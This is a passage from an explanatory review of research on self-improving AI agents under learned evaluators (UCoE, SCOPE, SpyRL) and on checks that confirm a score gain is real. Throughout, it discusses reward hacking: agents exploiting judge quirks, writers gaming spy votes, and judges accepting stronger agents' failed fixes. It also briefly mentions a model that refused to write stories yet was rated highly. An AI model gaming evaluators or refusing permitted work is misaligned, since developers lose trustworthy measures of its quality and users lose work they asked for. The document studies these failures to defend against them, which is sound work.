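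For open-ended tasks, *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses examples with known faults instead. Its system, UCoE, doesn't change any model's weights. The evaluator is a program that combines a language model's scores on several criteria. It finds the weakest aspect of a draft, the agent revises the draft once, and the evaluator chooses between the two versions. If it chooses the revision, the agent may save short advice for later tasks.

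To test an evaluator, UCoE takes a response and makes a copy with one deliberate fault. The copy might omit something the user asked for, add an unsupported claim or include irrelevant material. If the evaluator picks the intact version in a share pⱼ of the pairs with fault j, its "driving capacity" is

C = ¼ · minⱼ (2pⱼ − 1).

An evaluator's capacity depends only on the kind of fault it detects least reliably. Suppose evaluator A picks the intact version for 95% of omissions, 90% of irrelevant additions and 60% of unsupported claims, while the figures for evaluator B are 80%, 80% and 75%. A has the better average, but its capacity is 0.05 and B's is 0.125, so UCoE chooses B. An agent working under A could add unsupported claims with little risk.

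A language model periodically proposes new evaluators based on the tasks so far. A new evaluator replaces the current one only if it does better on the kind of fault the current one handles worst, wins more comparisons than it loses on a separate set of pairs, and is not noticeably worse on any kind of fault. New criteria can come from the agent's recent work, but that work can't change what counts as a fault in these tests, so an evaluator that had merely adapted to the agent's habits would gain no advantage.

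On six open-ended benchmarks, a separate LLM judge preferred UCoE's answers to the same agent's unrevised answers 59.0% of the time with Qwen3-8B and 57.2% with Qwen3.8-27B, counting ties as half a win. On story prompts, the figures were 62.8% and 63.9%. Changing the evaluator accounts for only a small part of the gain. On one benchmark, UCoE won 58.3% of comparisons, compared with 56.6% for a version with a fixed evaluator and 50.8% for a version without revisions.

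Results on checkable tasks give some independent support for UCoE. It solved 17 of 75 spreadsheet tasks (22.7%), four more than the unaided agent (17.3%). On a set of hard programming problems, the pass rate stayed at 21.6% with UCoE but fell to between 16.9% and 18.9% with four other methods of revising with model feedback. Running the tests before accepting a revision would have prevented those drops.

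The pairs with known faults seem to be a useful guide, but only until an evaluator judges them all correctly. In two updates on story prompts, the capacity rose from −0.06 and −0.02 to 0.25, and the new evaluators also chose better between ordinary drafts and revisions, by 10.2 and 4.7 points. A capacity of 0.25 is the maximum and means that the evaluator chose correctly in every pair, so no later candidate can beat it unless new pairs expose a mistake. If the agent then develops a fault that none of the pairs represent, such as an image in every sentence, the tests provide no reason to replace the evaluator. Xu and colleagues also point out that a single mistake can affect later tasks, because one evaluator diagnoses the faults, selects the answer and decides what the agent remembers.

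*SCOPE* (2026) keeps the judge and agent from drifting together by holding the judge fixed. One model writes increasingly difficult tasks, another learns to solve them, and an unchanging copy of the original model judges the answers. When the task writer was also fixed, progress stalled after the first round. The fixed judge can't shift along with the agent, but it keeps any bias it started with.

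### Turning an open-ended task into a checkable one

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, replace the question "Is this story good?" with one that has a known answer. RLSVR stands for reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards, and their version of it, SpyRL, is based on the party game *Who Is the Spy?*

Suppose the brief is about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter from a drowned brother. Four players see the whole brief. The fifth, the spy, sees it with about 20% of the text hidden, perhaps the part about the drowning. All five write a story, read one another's stories and vote on who had the incomplete brief. The program assigned the roles, so it can check each vote, giving the voter 1 for identifying the spy and 0 otherwise.

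The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive. If m is the number of votes for the spy, mⱼ the number for ordinary writer j, and m̄ the average over the four ordinary writers, then

spy's reward = −β(m − m̄), and writer j's reward = (β/4)(m − m̄) − λ(mⱼ − m̄).

The constants β and λ set the strength of the two terms. Suppose both equal 1, the spy gets three votes, two ordinary writers get one each and the other two get none. The ordinary writers' average, m̄, is 0.5. The spy's reward is −2.5, the ordinary writers with one vote get 0.125 each, and those with none get 1.125 each. Training alternates between writing and voting, so the voters improve as the stories do.

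Only the voters' reward can be fully checked. A writer's reward still depends on the opinions of language models, although those models have trained on a question with a definite answer. Training the voters improved results on a mathematics test: the full method reached 79.5%, a version whose voters never learned reached 72.3%, and the starting model scored 68.2%. When Xu and colleagues used the game's signal to guide revisions without any training, the revised answers lost to the originals more often than they won.

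The substitute task is useful only if the stories that attract more suspicion are also worse. In 100 games with story prompts, GPT-4o ranked all five stories by quality, and those with more votes tended to rank lower. But the ranking includes the spy's story, which is likely to be worse because the spy lacked part of the brief. A stricter test would include only the stories by the four writers who had the same information.

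Blind human comparisons are more convincing. Ten doctoral students ranked anonymous responses to 400 prompts, 40 prompts each. They placed the trained 4-billion-parameter model above its starting version for 80.0% of the prompts in one set and 85.0% in the other. An improvement this large is hard to dismiss, although we can't tell how much readers would agree because only one person judged each prompt.

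Training with the SpyRL game worked about as well as training on rubric scores from GPT-4o. GPT-4o preferred the SpyRL model's writing 48.9% and 48.2% of the time on the two sets. It rated that model slightly better for novelty and emotion and worse for coherence and consistency. The comparison may have favoured the rubric-trained model, which had learned from GPT-4o's own scores. SpyRL's main advantage so far is that it saved about $900 in judging costs.

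Training with a checkable reward doesn't improve every kind of work. A model trained on the game with mathematics problems became worse at creative writing, winning 40.9% of comparisons with the untrained model. A model trained on it with summaries won 59.1%, presumably because summaries and stories both need organization and consistency.

Even with stories, the game may reward something that readers don't want. A writer can avoid suspicion by mentioning the lighthouse, the letter and the drowning in the first paragraph to prove that it saw the whole brief. A better story might hold back the drowning until the end, but the voters could think the writer didn't know about it. Wang, Shi and colleagues do not report such behaviour, and their readers liked the results, but with longer training the writers could learn to mention details just to show they saw the brief, even when this makes the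 story worse.

### Confirming that a gain is real

All four designs make it harder for an agent to raise its score without improving, but none makes it impossible. Developers therefore need evidence that played no part in the optimization. The four main kinds exclude different explanations for a higher score:

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A different LLM judge | The agent has exploited a quirk of the original judge | Both judges share the weakness |
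| Blind comparison by experts | Only language models see the improvement | The work has faults that are invisible on reading, or other readers have different tastes |
| Fresh tasks | The agent has memorized answers or fits only the old tasks | The agent can fool the evaluator on any task |
| Real outcomes, such as merged code | The improvement exists only in tests | The outcome had another cause, or problems will appear later |

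Scoring the work with a different judge is the cheapest check, so it makes sense to start there. That judge should come from another developer and have no connection with the one used in training. Even then, agreement between judges proves little by itself, since GPT-4.1 gave high ratings to the model that refused to write stories. Adding more judges helps only if their mistakes differ. Hiding an agent's own account of its work may not be enough either. In the main experiment of *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, the judges accepted more of the stronger agents' failed fixes even though they saw only the issue and the code change, not the agent's closing message.

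The confirming model's results must also stay hidden from the optimizer. Li, Jin and colleagues did this when they had an agent design a benchmark that would be difficult for other models. The agent could have exploited the peculiarities of the two models it tested against, so the researchers also tested a third and never showed the agent its scores. With detailed human guidance, the agent made a benchmark on which the first two models scored 43.5 and 51.2. The third scored 39.1, so the benchmark was also difficult for a model whose scores the agent had not seen.

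Blind comparison by experts is the best direct evidence of writing quality, but detecting small improvements takes many comparisons. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.5/√n, where n is the number of independent comparisons. If readers prefer the new version 60% of the time, about 100 comparisons are enough to put the result two standard errors above 50%. If they prefer it 52% of the time, it takes about 2,500. Most single prompt edits are probably closer to the second case, so it is more practical to let the optimizer make many edits and then ask experts to compare the final agent with the original.

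The people who built the system should not be among the experts, and the comparison should include a version optimized in the ordinary way. The experts also need enough information to see the faults that matter. Engineers at Meta who could only read code changes missed most of the faulty ones, so for software, blind review has to accompany testing rather than replace it.

Fresh tasks can expose judge hacking only when a different evaluator marks them. In Wahi's set of contract-editing cases, the same LLM judge marked the 19 held-out cases and the rest. If the optimizer had found a phrase that raised this judge's marks, the agent would have used it on all 100 cases, and both pass rates would have risen. Fresh tasks also lose their value with use. A developer who tries 50 versions and releases the one with the best held-out score has optimized against the held-out tasks, and needs another set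 for an unbiased estimate.

Real outcomes, such as whether maintainers merge a change, are the hardest to fake. Maintainers can object to faults that nobody put in a rubric, which is why METR's reviews found so many problems that the tests had missed. But projects also reject good changes for reasons unrelated to the code, and a rising merge rate may only mean that the agent is getting easier issues. Developers could rule out easier issues as the cause by assigning issues at random to the old and new versions of the agent, without telling maintainers which version wrote each change. They would then have to follow the merged changes for some months, because maintainers sometimes approve changes that don't work, as *Merged, Not Measured* found for speed improvements.
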